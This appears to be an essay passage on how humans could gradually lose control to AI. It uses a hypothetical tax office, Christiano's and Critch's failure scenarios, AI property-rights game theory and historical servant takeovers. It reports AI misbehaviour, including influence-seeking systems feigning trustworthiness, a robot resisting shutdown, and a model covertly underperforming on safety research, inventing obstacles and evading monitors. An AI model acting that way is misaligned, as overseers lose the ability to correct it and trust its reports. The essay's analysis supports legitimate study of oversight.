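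But managers were never entirely safe from shareholders. In 2021 a small investment firm called Engine No. 1, which held about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, persuaded enough large shareholders to vote with it to put three of its candidates on the oil company's board. They could do this because they understood the business well enough to judge its managers, and because the company had to respect the vote. Millidge expects AI managers to know more than their investors and act faster, which would make them harder for investors to judge. One reader of the LessWrong copy of his essay replied that the problem disappears if people learn to make AI systems that share their owners' goals. That is right, and it means that owners' control depends on how faithfully their agents serve them.

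British landowners show how owners can lose power while keeping their property. In 1873 about 7,000 people owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom, and hereditary landowners filled the House of Lords, which could block any law. Then railways and steamships brought cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of wheat fell by more than half between 1877 and 1894, and farm rents fell by about a quarter. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that taxed land. After two general elections and a threat to create hundreds of new peers, they passed the Parliament Act of 1911. The act removed their veto over money bills and allowed them only to delay most others.

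Nobody confiscated the estates, and families whose land held coal or lay under a growing city did very well. The Dukes of Westminster, whose family owned the fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, are still among the richest people in Britain. One reader of Millidge's essay thought the nobility's heirs were doing so well that the example supported the opposite conclusion, while another asked what had become of the French royals and the Qing dynasty.

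Both have a point. British landowners kept their wealth because the people who displaced them, mostly industrialists and middle-class voters, owned property too and wanted the law to protect it. This is the mechanism Hanson describes, and it protected the landowners' money but not their rule. Russian landowners lost both in 1917 to people who had no such interest. The comparison also makes the position of people who own machines look safer than it is in one respect, because a ruined landowner could still take up another occupation, such as banking, and people may not have that option if machines do the work.

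Colonised peoples are a harder test, because their conquerors respected one another's property but still took property from the colonised. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823) the United States Supreme Court ruled that Native Americans could occupy their land but could sell it only to the government, so they held land under different rules from their white neighbours. In 1887 Congress began to split tribal land into individual plots and open the surplus to settlers. Native American holdings fell from about 138 million acres that year to about 50 million in 1934.

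Much the same happened in New Zealand, where Butler kept sheep. The Treaty of Waitangi guaranteed Māori their lands in 1840. In 1848 the British Crown bought much of the South Island from the Ngāi Tahu people for £2,000, then failed to set aside most of the land it had promised to leave them. From 1865 a special court turned shared Māori ownership into individual titles, which settlers could buy much more easily, and by 1939 Māori held about 9 percent of the North Island.

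In both countries the people who took property used courts and contracts, and settlers went on trusting their own deeds. So a legal system can rob one group without frightening the rest, as long as everyone can see who belongs to that group. Mowshowitz expects machines to do this to people, and the line would be easy to draw, since nobody is likely to confuse a person with a machine. Hanson did say that the machines must use the same law among themselves as with people. These cases suggest that this condition is the most likely to fail, and that an ordinary change in the law can break it.

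### Shares for everyone

The simplest remedy for concentrated ownership is to spread it. Trammell and Patel suggest helping small savers pool their money, making it easier for fast-growing firms to sell shares to the public, and taxing large inheritances while topping up small ones. These measures would raise people's incomes a great deal.

Spreading ownership of the machines among all citizens would do little for their control of them, and might reduce it. The Pennsylvania Railroad's managers were powerful because its ownership was so widely spread. A public fund that voted everybody's shares as one block would avoid this problem, though citizens would then have to keep control of the fund.

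### Taxing the machines

A *robot tax* is meant to tax a machine's work about as heavily as a person's. Most governments tax wages more than capital, which gives a firm a reason to replace a clerk with software even when the clerk is slightly better value. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, the unit AI companies already charge by. With a 10 percent tax, an AI company would pay the government 10 cents on every dollar of tokens it sold.

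The tax would go to the country where the customer uses the model, so poor countries without AI companies would get some of the money. The cloud firms whose computers run the models would check the count. If they couldn't verify it, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, auditors would inspect the system. Models that people run on their own computers are an unsolved problem.

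Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt sales between businesses, so as not to discourage investment. This is sensible while people do most of the consuming, which is the stage the proposal is meant for. But in the example above, only people consume anything, so they would pay the whole tax out of their 3 points, while a machine-run entity that reinvested everything would pay nothing. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about consumption taxes in general. A token tax could pay for pensions, but it wouldn't slow the transfer of capital.

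A tax on capital itself would slow it, if governments could collect the tax. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. With returns of 5 percent, the low-tax country takes around a decade to hold twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one, but with returns of 100 percent it takes a year at most. Robot factories would also need no local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, and a tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

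Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax wouldn't stop owners from saving less. If they insist on earning 4 percent after tax, then under a 50 percent tax a machine has to earn 8 percent before anyone will build it. Investors would build fewer machines, and wages would fall. This objection is strong as long as most people live on wages, but it weakens as wages disappear.

Any of these taxes needs a government that still answers to its citizens. Trammell and Patel think a government could still do so, because people can have power by being able to destroy things as well as by being needed to make them, and a society might deliberately keep some of that destructive ability widely spread. In a comment under the essay, Kulveit or one of his co-authors replied that an engineered virus threatens people much more than it threatens a state that runs on machines. A threatened state would also have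 a reason to want fewer people around. The reply seems right, and it would also be dangerous for a tax system to rely on citizens being able to start epidemics.

### Should machines have rights?

The most surprising proposal is to let the machines own things. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this would make people safer, whether or not AI systems are conscious. They consider AIs that can plan, have goals people don't share, and are powerful enough to be dangerous. Under present law, the owner of such a system will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system will have reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein give the two sides these payoffs:

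| | AIs attack | AIs leave people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People leave AIs alone | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AIs face a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the AIs do, people do better by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of nothing if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs are peaceful. The AIs can reason in the same way, so both attack and get 1,000, although both would have preferred peace.

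Promising not to delete the AIs doesn't reliably help. With these numbers, people could go on exploiting the AIs but leave them 1,500 of the 5,000, which is more than the 1,000 the AIs would get by fighting. But if a one-sided victory is worth only 3,999, no such deal exists, because the AIs would need more than 1,000 not to fight, and that would leave people with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Every such concession also leaves people with less than they could otherwise take, so the AIs have good reason to expect people to go back on it later.

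Trade is different because both sides gain. If AIs could make contracts, own property and sue, they could sell a cancer drug for computing time, and then make millions of further bargains. Suppose future trade brings each side an extra 10,000, an invented figure. That raises the value of peace to each side from 3,000 to 13,000, far more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Peace still isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing each side that the other intends to trade.

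The argument depends on people having something to sell. The usual reason to think they will is *comparative advantage*. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from surgery. In the same way, AIs might pay people for work that AIs do better, if the AIs' time is worth more elsewhere. But if running a typing machine costs less than feeding the secretary, the machine will replace the secretary, as machines replaced farm horses. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights will do little good once people's comparative advantage runs out.

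The more serious objection for ownership is that giving AIs property rights removes the main barrier to the 166-year transfer. Mowshowitz thinks that if AIs can own capital, they will end up with all of it, even if everybody respects human property. Salib and Goldstein raise a similar worry, that AIs might use these rights to build up enough resources to overpower people. They answer that the important question is whether AIs would gain more by overpowering people than by continuing to trade, not whether they could overpower them.

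That is a reasonable answer to the fear of revolt, but it doesn't deal with drift, in which AIs never attack anyone but own more each year. Such rights might well make revolt less likely and drift more likely, so a government would have to decide which it feared more.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs the right to copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their affairs private. They also suggest that the law could stop recognising the property of any AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous. They leave open whether AIs should vote, noting that foreign companies own property securely in many countries without voting there.

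With Arbel, they have also proposed a more cautious arrangement, the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. AIs would run the company, which could hold property and make contracts, but identifiable people would have to own it. A public register would let a bank check which AI had authority to spend the company's money, and how much. The ownership rule keeps the capital in human hands, so the transfer never starts. It also puts the owners in much the same position as the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders, except that their managers would think far faster than they do.

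## How could machines that do the work come to make the decisions?

Doing the work is not enough for a machine to decide what work gets done. Shareholders can lose control of a company because its managers are people, who want some things and refuse to do others, but a machine that runs a company or a ministry need not want anything. Nor do workers necessarily lose their leverage to machines, since it may go to their employer or to nobody.

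Imagine a national tax office that buys an AI system solely to recommend which tax returns its officials should investigate.

### How advice turns into a decision

In the first year, an official reads each return, looks at the recommendation and decides for herself. The recommendations turn out to be better than the officials' own judgement, so the office makes them the default. The form now arrives filled in, and anyone who disagrees has to write down why. An official who accepts a bad recommendation can say that most of her colleagues would have done the same, but one who rejects a good recommendation is solely responsible for the mistake.

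Reviewers then get less time for each case. An official who handled 40 returns in an eight-hour day had 12 minutes for each. Now that she only checks the system's work, the office gives her 400, which leaves 72 seconds. Explanations from the system may not help. *The HITL Rubber Stamp Problem* (Pan, 2026) describes a 2024 Harvard Business School study of 228 evaluators. Those who saw an AI's recommendations with explanations sided with the AI 19 percentage points more often than a control group, and a written rationale added another 5 points. Pan concludes that better explanations produced worse oversight. That follows only if the advice was often wrong, but even if it was usually right, a supervisor can no longer treat the reviewer's agreement as an independent check.

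Conscientious managers may reduce review even further. Suppose the system gets 10 of 1,000 returns wrong. Officials overrule it 20 times, correctly in 5 cases and wrongly in 15. The office ends up with 20 errors, where the system alone would have made 10. A sensible manager who sees this will tell the staff to overrule the system less. But they will then make fewer good corrections too, and those may include the cases that matter most, such as a family wrongly accused of fraud.

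Skills fade as experienced people leave. If 8 percent of the staff go each year and their replacements learn only to work with the system, 43 percent of the people who could assess a difficult return unaided remain after ten years, and 19 percent after twenty. Those who stay get out of practice. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues found signs of this at four Polish clinics, among experienced doctors who examine patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. Before the clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28 percent of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22 percent of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

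People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. A tax official who forgets long division is no worse off either. But officials need to be able to recognise a wrong assessment, because otherwise they can't tell when to use the authority they still have.

Meanwhile, switching the system off gets harder. The tax office closes branches it no longer needs. Parliament knows the system can cope, so it passes a tax code with thousands of special rates, which no human staff could apply by the filing deadline. The minister could still order a shutdown by signing one page, but the state would then struggle to pay its pensions. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano gave two reasons why people might be unable to take back work they had delegated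 on a huge scale: they would have no other options, and the system could stop them. In the tax office, nobody attempts a shutdown because there is no other option, and the system does nothing to prevent one.

The system's outputs also start to shape later choices. Officials investigate the tax returns it recommends, their investigations produce the statistics on tax evasion, and the ministry uses those statistics to write next year's policy and to train the next version of the system. If the system misses some kind of fraud, hardly anyone investigates it, so it looks rare in the statistics. The minister still chooses between policies, but she knows little about tax evasion except what the system has found.

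Something like the early part of this has happened in Australia. From 2015 its welfare agency used a program, later known as Robodebt, that averaged people's yearly income from tax records and demanded repayment of benefits, with little human checking. The averages were often wrong for people with irregular work. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before it conceded a legal challenge in 2019. The program was crude and had no power over the government, whose ministers wanted the savings and could have stopped it. Even so, reversing it took about four years, and people outside the agency had to force the change.

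The imaginary tax system's power depends on what happens when somebody wants a different result. Suppose the minister orders it to investigate fewer small restaurants and more property companies. If its recommendations change the next week and stay changed, she is in charge, no matter how few of the files anyone reads. She loses power only when such orders stop working, which could happen whether or not the machine wants them to fail.

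### Control that nobody takes

Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) first describes a failure that could happen without a hostile machine. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try a thousand ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice and keep whichever works, but nobody can use the same method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because success can't be measured quickly. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goal, so that police forces reduce reported crime rather than actual crime, and companies increase their measured profits by manipulating customers.

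The tax office might judge its system by the money each investigation recovers and the number of complaints. The system could recover more by picking people who can't afford a lawyer and pay up at once, and draw fewer complaints by picking people who don't know how to complain. Parliament could notice this and add a measure of fairness. Christiano thinks such repairs will work for a while, but that finding the flaws will eventually become too hard for people, who will hand the job to more machines trained on some other measurable goal. There may be no moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really will be getting richer.

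The AI researcher Andrew Critch explains why organisations might keep delegating anyway in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story of the "Production Web", companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for banks and regulators to follow. Their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them, and courts find no harm because everything is cheap. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and air that people need to live.

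Critch then retells the story twice with the same ending, first with engineers automated before managers, then with banks that automate themselves to keep up. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one friend wanders off, the rest keep going and the friend catches up. It hardly matters who is in front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave the group. Critch therefore thinks that fixing one AI system or closing one company would not be enough, and that people would also have to reduce the competition.

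Taxpayers can't switch to a cheaper tax office, so the pressure on it to use AI would come from taxpayers rather than competitors. If companies use AI to write 50,000-page returns full of arrangements that no official has seen before, the office needs AI to read them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who should be accountable for controlling AI, says that control is "given away" rather than taken. It describes AI developers in a similar position to the tax office, because each company can slow its own work but "none can slow the others".

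Christiano doubted the Production Web and asked Critch why the owners' own systems would serve them so badly. He argued that a system working for a company's board would warn it that it was heading for ruin. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, added that a few powerful governments could force a halt, since they are already willing to regulate companies and invade small countries over much less than human extinction. Critch answered that each step might be too small to make leaders meet and bargain. He gave at least a 10 percent chance to extinction through a race between cultures, and at most about 3 percent to a takeover by a single system.

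Those percentages are guesses, and Christiano and Shulman have the stronger argument about extinction, because nearly everyone would want to prevent it. Their reply is weaker for smaller losses. A minister's faithful adviser might tell her that the tax system gets slightly less fair each year, and she might reasonably decide that fixing it can wait until after the election. Drift explains how people could lose control of things they care about only moderately, but it doesn't by itself explain how they would let themselves die.

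### Systems with aims of their own

In the second half of *What failure looks like*, some of the machines do seek influence. Training repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps the changes that score well. Suppose one version of the tax system assesses returns well because that is its only aim, while another does so because good work leads people to rely on it more, which increases its influence. Both get the same score, so training doesn't favor the first. If developers reward whichever system *seems* more trustworthy, a system that seeks influence has a reason to seem trustworthy.

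Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce a system that seeks influence. He worries because far more goals would make influence useful than would match what developers intend. He is partly reassured because developers improve systems gradually, and might get one that roughly does the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to gain by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it less likely, but possible, that it would nearly always appear even if developers made a serious effort to prevent it.

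Control might then end suddenly, for instance during a war or natural disaster, when many automated systems fail together and people can't manage without them. It might also end quietly, if leaders keep their "nominal authority" but institutions no longer follow their orders. In the tax office, the minister would order fewer investigations of restaurants and nothing would change. If she asked why, she would have to rely on the system for the answer.

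In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) classify drift as a systemic risk and a machine's pursuit of the wrong goals as misalignment, but they expect most real cases to combine the two. The tax office could easily become such a case. Over thirty years, drift might leave the office unable to function without its system, and a system with aims of its own would then have far more to gain by ignoring an order than it had in the first year.

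### Why would a machine want to rule?

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world. They say intelligence is the ability to pursue a goal and doesn't supply one. In their view, people connect intelligence with dominance because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain social rank. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so they never needed a survival instinct.

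LeCun and Zador support this with examples from other animals. Orangutans are very clever and live mostly alone, and female orangutans don't seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy. Even among people, those who seek power are rarely the most intelligent. They worry instead about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality. Even in the worst case, they expect robots to stay under human command, so humans alone would be to blame for the outcome.

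The computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed with LeCun in a public exchange that year. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without instinct or hatred, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the coffee arrives. He said designers would have to be extremely foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add new safeguards when it misbehaved. He also said a machine built only to stop a dangerous one would win if it had equal computing power.

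The first part of LeCun's reply works for fetching coffee, which is a task that ends, but most jobs worth delegating never do. A tax office, for example, has new returns to assess every year. His point about foolish designers assumes that they know what goal they have put into the machine, but Christiano fears that training could give it a goal nobody chose. The orangutan example shows that an intelligent creature need not want power, but not whether training will produce a creature like that.

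LeCun and Zador do show that Turing was wrong to infer that machines would take control just because they were cleverer. Anyone who expects machines to seek power has to find the cause in how people train and use them. But this argument doesn't apply to the Production Web, where no machine would have to seek power.

### Would slow adoption keep people in charge?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for doubt. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later that year, they compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow to arrive. After developers build a model, they have to turn it into a useful product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage can only go so fast, and a better model doesn't remove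 the limits on later stages. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of the delay are well known.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, so there are many points at which to intervene. The American tax authority supports their case rather well, since in the mid-2020s it still kept its main records of individual taxpayers on software first written in the 1960s. An AI system would have to get past budget committees, unions, judges and auditors before a tax office could use it, and each of them could demand changes. Many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so even an AI that improved its own design couldn't remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without first giving it the right values, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

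Kapoor and Narayanan distrust most evidence of rapid adoption, because people can have access to a tool without using it for anything important. Almost a year after ChatGPT got its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users tried them on a given day. In a 2024 survey, about 12 percent of American doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. In a later paper, described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors identify another obstacle. They argue that the reliability of AI agents lags behind their accuracy, so developers should measure the two separately. An AI tax system that is right 95 percent of the time is hard to use if nobody can predict which 5 percent it will get wrong.

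*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests one way it might differ. Unlike electricity, which people had to install in factories, very advanced AI systems might adapt themselves to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own adoption. It also gives the opposing case that licensing, liability and public resistance will slow AI however capable it becomes. It finds that current figures fit either view, since people have taken up AI at unprecedented speed but its effects haven't shown up in the economy as a whole.

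The adoption figures from 2024 and 2025 are out of date by late 2026. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so adoption can be fast where the users are experts and few outside rules apply. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

Even if the change is slow, people can still lose control. The tax office could take thirty years to become helpless, just as British landowners took decades to lose control of government. Slowness helps only if people use the time to notice what they are giving up. Jedlička expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, which might help people notice. A country that kept its human assessors could show its neighbours what they had lost, though the neighbours might not care if they had become much richer.

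### What present systems do

Sharma and colleagues have made the most direct measurements of people handing over their own judgement. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The team used software that protects users' privacy to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude on whether they could leave users with false beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions and messages that should express their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and health.

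In some of these conversations, users asked for romantic messages word for word, through 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and seemed to send them unchanged. A few regretted it later and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and that users gave them a thumbs-up more often than usual. This is close to what Christiano feared, because a company that trains its chatbot to win approval could end up training it to take over people's choices.

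The study mostly measures what could happen to users, because the researchers rarely saw what people did after closing the chat. The increase may only reflect a change in which users left ratings. Also, someone who lets a chatbot write a love letter doesn't give it any say in who governs. The data come from one company's consumer product, so they are weak evidence about offices or ministries.

In "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46 percent of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so giving it up would presumably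 hurt already. But researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't show what share of all research the agents could do. They also don't show agents choosing the research questions, which a laboratory could still do itself even if it delegated every four-hour task.

Another OpenAI report from that month, "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", is closer to the second half of Christiano's essay. OpenAI's staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. It completed about 10 percent of the graded items in the safety version and about 16 percent in the other, without saying that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about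 the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right for the model to refuse many of the tasks openly.

OpenAI's staff had assigned the work and believed they were getting the model's best effort, but something in the model affected how well it did the work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this, and the company never found the exact cause. The gap also grew during training, which gives some reason to doubt LeCun's confidence that designers choose a machine's goals. None of this shows that the model was seeking power, since a worker can drag his feet on a job he dislikes without wanting to take over. But if the tax system quietly did worse work on the cases it had doubts about, the minister would have lost a little control even though no one had openly disobeyed her.

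In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR didn't find that the models were misaligned, but its main reason for reassurance gets weaker as models become more capable. According to *Who Can Say No?*, a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly has similarly warned that preventing a critical incident now doesn't ensure control of more capable systems later.

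### When is a veto real?

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point and improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British law.

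Some laws already reserve decisions for people. Since 2018, EU data-protection law has generally given people the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by automated means. This leaves a gap, because an office can add a person who approves everything. The EU's highest court narrowed that gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

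"Human oversight" is a vague requirement, though. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control and warn that regulations could blur the two. Control works before or during an action, as when an official stops a demand from going out. Oversight sets policy or reviews results afterwards, so an office that promises it may have no way to stop anything in time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that arrangements with a person in the loop often fail for reasons outside that person's control, and that the law may then make the person a scapegoat. For example, an official with 72 seconds per return can't prevent many errors, but she could be blamed for all of them because she signed the returns.

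Requiring a person to approve every decision is therefore a poor plan. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, writing in their original essay that the person usually ends up approving decisions without scrutiny, or a less safe competitor wins by skipping the approval. It makes more sense to reserve for people a few decisions that determine the rest. In the tax office, these would include what the system should aim for, how to measure its success, and whether to keep it, which a minister would have time to consider each year.

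Her veto is useful only if she can tell when to use it. The tax office could test whether officials can do this by slipping 100 wrong assessments into the pile. If they catch 12, they have a working veto over about 12 percent of errors of that kind. Airport security services test staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary bags and counting how many the staff spot. The rate at which officials overrule the system is a worse measure, because a low rate could mean that the system is excellent or that nobody is paying attention.

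She also needs facts that the system didn't select. Several tax authorities already investigate some returns at random, which can reveal a kind of fraud that their usual methods miss. Having people do these investigations instead of the system would also keep them in practice. Christiano would probably say that this helps until the returns become too complicated for people to understand, so parliament would have to keep the tax code simple enough for human assessors. That would cost money every year and seem wasteful in most years.

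Finally, the minister has to be able to say no to the system without ruining the country. The driver in *Erewhon* could stop his train but would lose his job for stopping it in the wrong place. A minister who can stop the tax system only by stopping pensions is in much the same position. The office could test this by running one region without the system for a month each year, which would show how much of the work people could still do and how much damage a longer shutdown would do.

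All this assumes that somebody will carry out her order. If she tells the office to switch the system off and it keeps running, she needs people who are willing to go and disconnect it.

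## When have servants, slaves and soldiers taken power from their masters?

Rulers need people to carry out their orders. They have often given that job to slaves, hired soldiers or household managers, some of whom later took power themselves.

A collection of takeovers alone would teach us very little about their causes, because masters who kept power may have depended on their subordinates just as much. A fairer test is to start with masters who depended heavily on a subordinate group and see what happened to them. In a rough version of this test using ten well-known cases, the group took power in five. In four, the masters kept power, either for good or until outsiders intervened. In the remaining case, the group overthrew several rulers before a later ruler destroyed it. The sample probably still exaggerates the danger, because chroniclers wrote about murdered kings and seldom about stewards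 who simply did their jobs.

### Soldiers who chose their rulers

Al-Mu'tasim, who ruled the Abbasid caliphate from Iraq between 833 and 842, built an army around Turkic soldiers from Central Asia, many of them slaves or former slaves. They had no families or estates in Iraq, so he expected them to be loyal to him alone. When they clashed with the people of Baghdad, he moved them and his court to a new capital at Samarra, about 125 kilometres up the Tigris.

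A later caliph, al-Mutawakkil, tried to reduce the power of their officers. In December 861 a group of officers killed him, probably with the support of his eldest son. Soldiers then installed and removed one caliph after another. By June 870 four caliphs, including al-Mutawakkil, had died violently, and a fifth had died at 24, possibly of poison.

The soldiers were a tiny part of an empire of tens of millions, but they were the main army near the court. Caliph al-Musta'in fled from them to Baghdad in 865. The governor there probably had more men, though he armed some only with clubs or bags of bricks. The soldiers in Samarra let another prince out of prison, swore allegiance to him and besieged Baghdad for most of a year. A spy put their army at 19,000 men and reported that hardly any soldiers remained in Samarra. When food ran short, the governor secretly negotiated al-Musta'in's removal.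 The settlement gave two thirds of the state's revenue to the Turkish soldiers and one third to the governor and his army.

But there was too little revenue to divide. Campopiano's *State, Land Tax and Agriculture in Iraq* (2012) describes a significant fall in Iraq's tax revenue between the Arab conquest and 945, in a state that relied mostly on land tax. New caliphs customarily gave the troops a bonus of ten months' pay, but the winner of the civil war could afford only two. His soldiers deposed him in 869 because he couldn't pay them, but they couldn't increase the state's revenue by replacing the caliph.

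They were also divided. Officers murdered rival officers, and ordinary soldiers rose against their own commanders as well as the court. The turmoil ended when a prince who had led the siege of Baghdad allied with the strongest Turkic faction and governed in his brother's name. The caliphs then recovered some of their authority for a few decades.

The *mamluks* of Egypt were more carefully trained slave soldiers. Dealers bought boys from non-Muslim lands, by the thirteenth century mostly from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The boys converted to Islam and grew up in barracks, where they learned to see the sultan as their father and one another as brothers. When their training ended, the sultan freed them and gave them posts. Rulers preferred them to freeborn soldiers, who had their own families to be loyal to.

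Sultan al-Salih had about a thousand mamluks by 1229. He died in 1249, while a French army was invading Egypt, and his mamluks defeated the French at al-Mansura in February 1250. His son Turanshah arrived that month and began giving the best posts to his own followers. On 2 May a group of al-Salih's officers killed Turanshah.

Historians disagree about how loyal these men had been to al-Salih, but the men were not loyal to his son. Their training had attached them to the man who bought them and to one another, which made them dangerous to his heir. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

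### Stewards and tax collectors

The *mayor of the palace* managed the household of a Frankish king, in what is now mostly France, Belgium and western Germany. The mayors came from the great noble families and gradually took over the court. The kings lost power to them over the century after 639, partly because several kings inherited the throne as children.

One mayor, Grimoald, tried too early to take the throne for his family. When the king of the eastern Franks died in 656, Grimoald sent the king's son to an Irish monastery and made his own son king. Rival Franks killed Grimoald, and his son's reign was short. Grimoald's relatives were more patient. Pepin of Herstal defeated his western rivals in 687 and ruled nearly all the Franks while leaving a king in place. When another king died in 737, Pepin's son Charles Martel didn't replace him. The throne stayed empty until 743, when Charles's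 sons faced revolts and found a new king to give their rule legitimacy. In 751 one of them, Pepin the Short, secured the pope's approval, deposed this last king, cut off the long hair that marked his royal blood and sent him to a monastery.

The best-known description of these helpless kings comes from Einhard, a courtier of the family that replaced them, so it is not impartial. Court records show Childebert III, king from 694 to 711, ruling against the mayor's relatives in lawsuits. The kings probably lost their power more slowly and less completely than their successors claimed. Still, the last of them had the title while somebody else had the soldiers and land, a position similar to that of the idle shareholders discussed earlier.

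In Bengal, the servant that took power was a corporation, the English East India Company. It traded there with the permission of the Mughal emperor, whose governor, the nawab, ruled the province almost independently. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 of the Company's troops, most of them Indian, against an army of some 50,000 at Plassey. He won largely because the nawab's general, Mir Jafar, had agreed to change sides, with encouragement from Bengal's richest bankers. Mir Jafar became nawab and owed the Company enormous sums. The Company replaced him three years later. After defeating his successor and the emperor in 1764, it obtained the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces in return for paying the emperor 2.6 million rupees a year.

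The 1765 agreement mattered more than Plassey because it let the Company pay for its army with the taxes of more than twenty million people. A nawab remained, and officials still did much of the governing in his name. By the Company's own accounts, it collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768, despite a terrible famine in between.

The Company's directors in London had not planned this conquest. They generally wanted profitable trade and disliked paying for wars, but a letter took around six months to reach Calcutta. By the time they objected to a decision, their agents had usually acted on it. So the Company's officers escaped their employers' control while taking over another government. Parliament later tightened its supervision of the Company, and the British Crown took over in 1858, after a mutiny by the Company's Indian soldiers grew into a general revolt.

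### Majorities that did the work

Saint-Domingue, the French colony that is now Haiti, grew about 40 percent of Europe's sugar and more than half its coffee in the 1780s. Nearly 500,000 enslaved people, roughly nine in ten of the population, lived there alongside some 30,000 white people and almost as many free people of colour. If outnumbering the masters and doing the work they depended on were enough for a takeover, the slaves should have taken power long before the revolt of 1791.

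By then the masters were fighting one another. The French Revolution had set royalist planters against poorer whites, and free people of colour, many of whom owned slaves, were fighting for equal rights. The slaves of the northern plain rose in August 1791 and burned hundreds of plantations. In 1793 Spain and Britain went to war with France. Spain armed and paid some of the rebels, and French officials freed the colony's slaves, largely to recruit them as soldiers. France confirmed their freedom in 1794, and the rebel general Toussaint Louverture left the Spanish to join the French.

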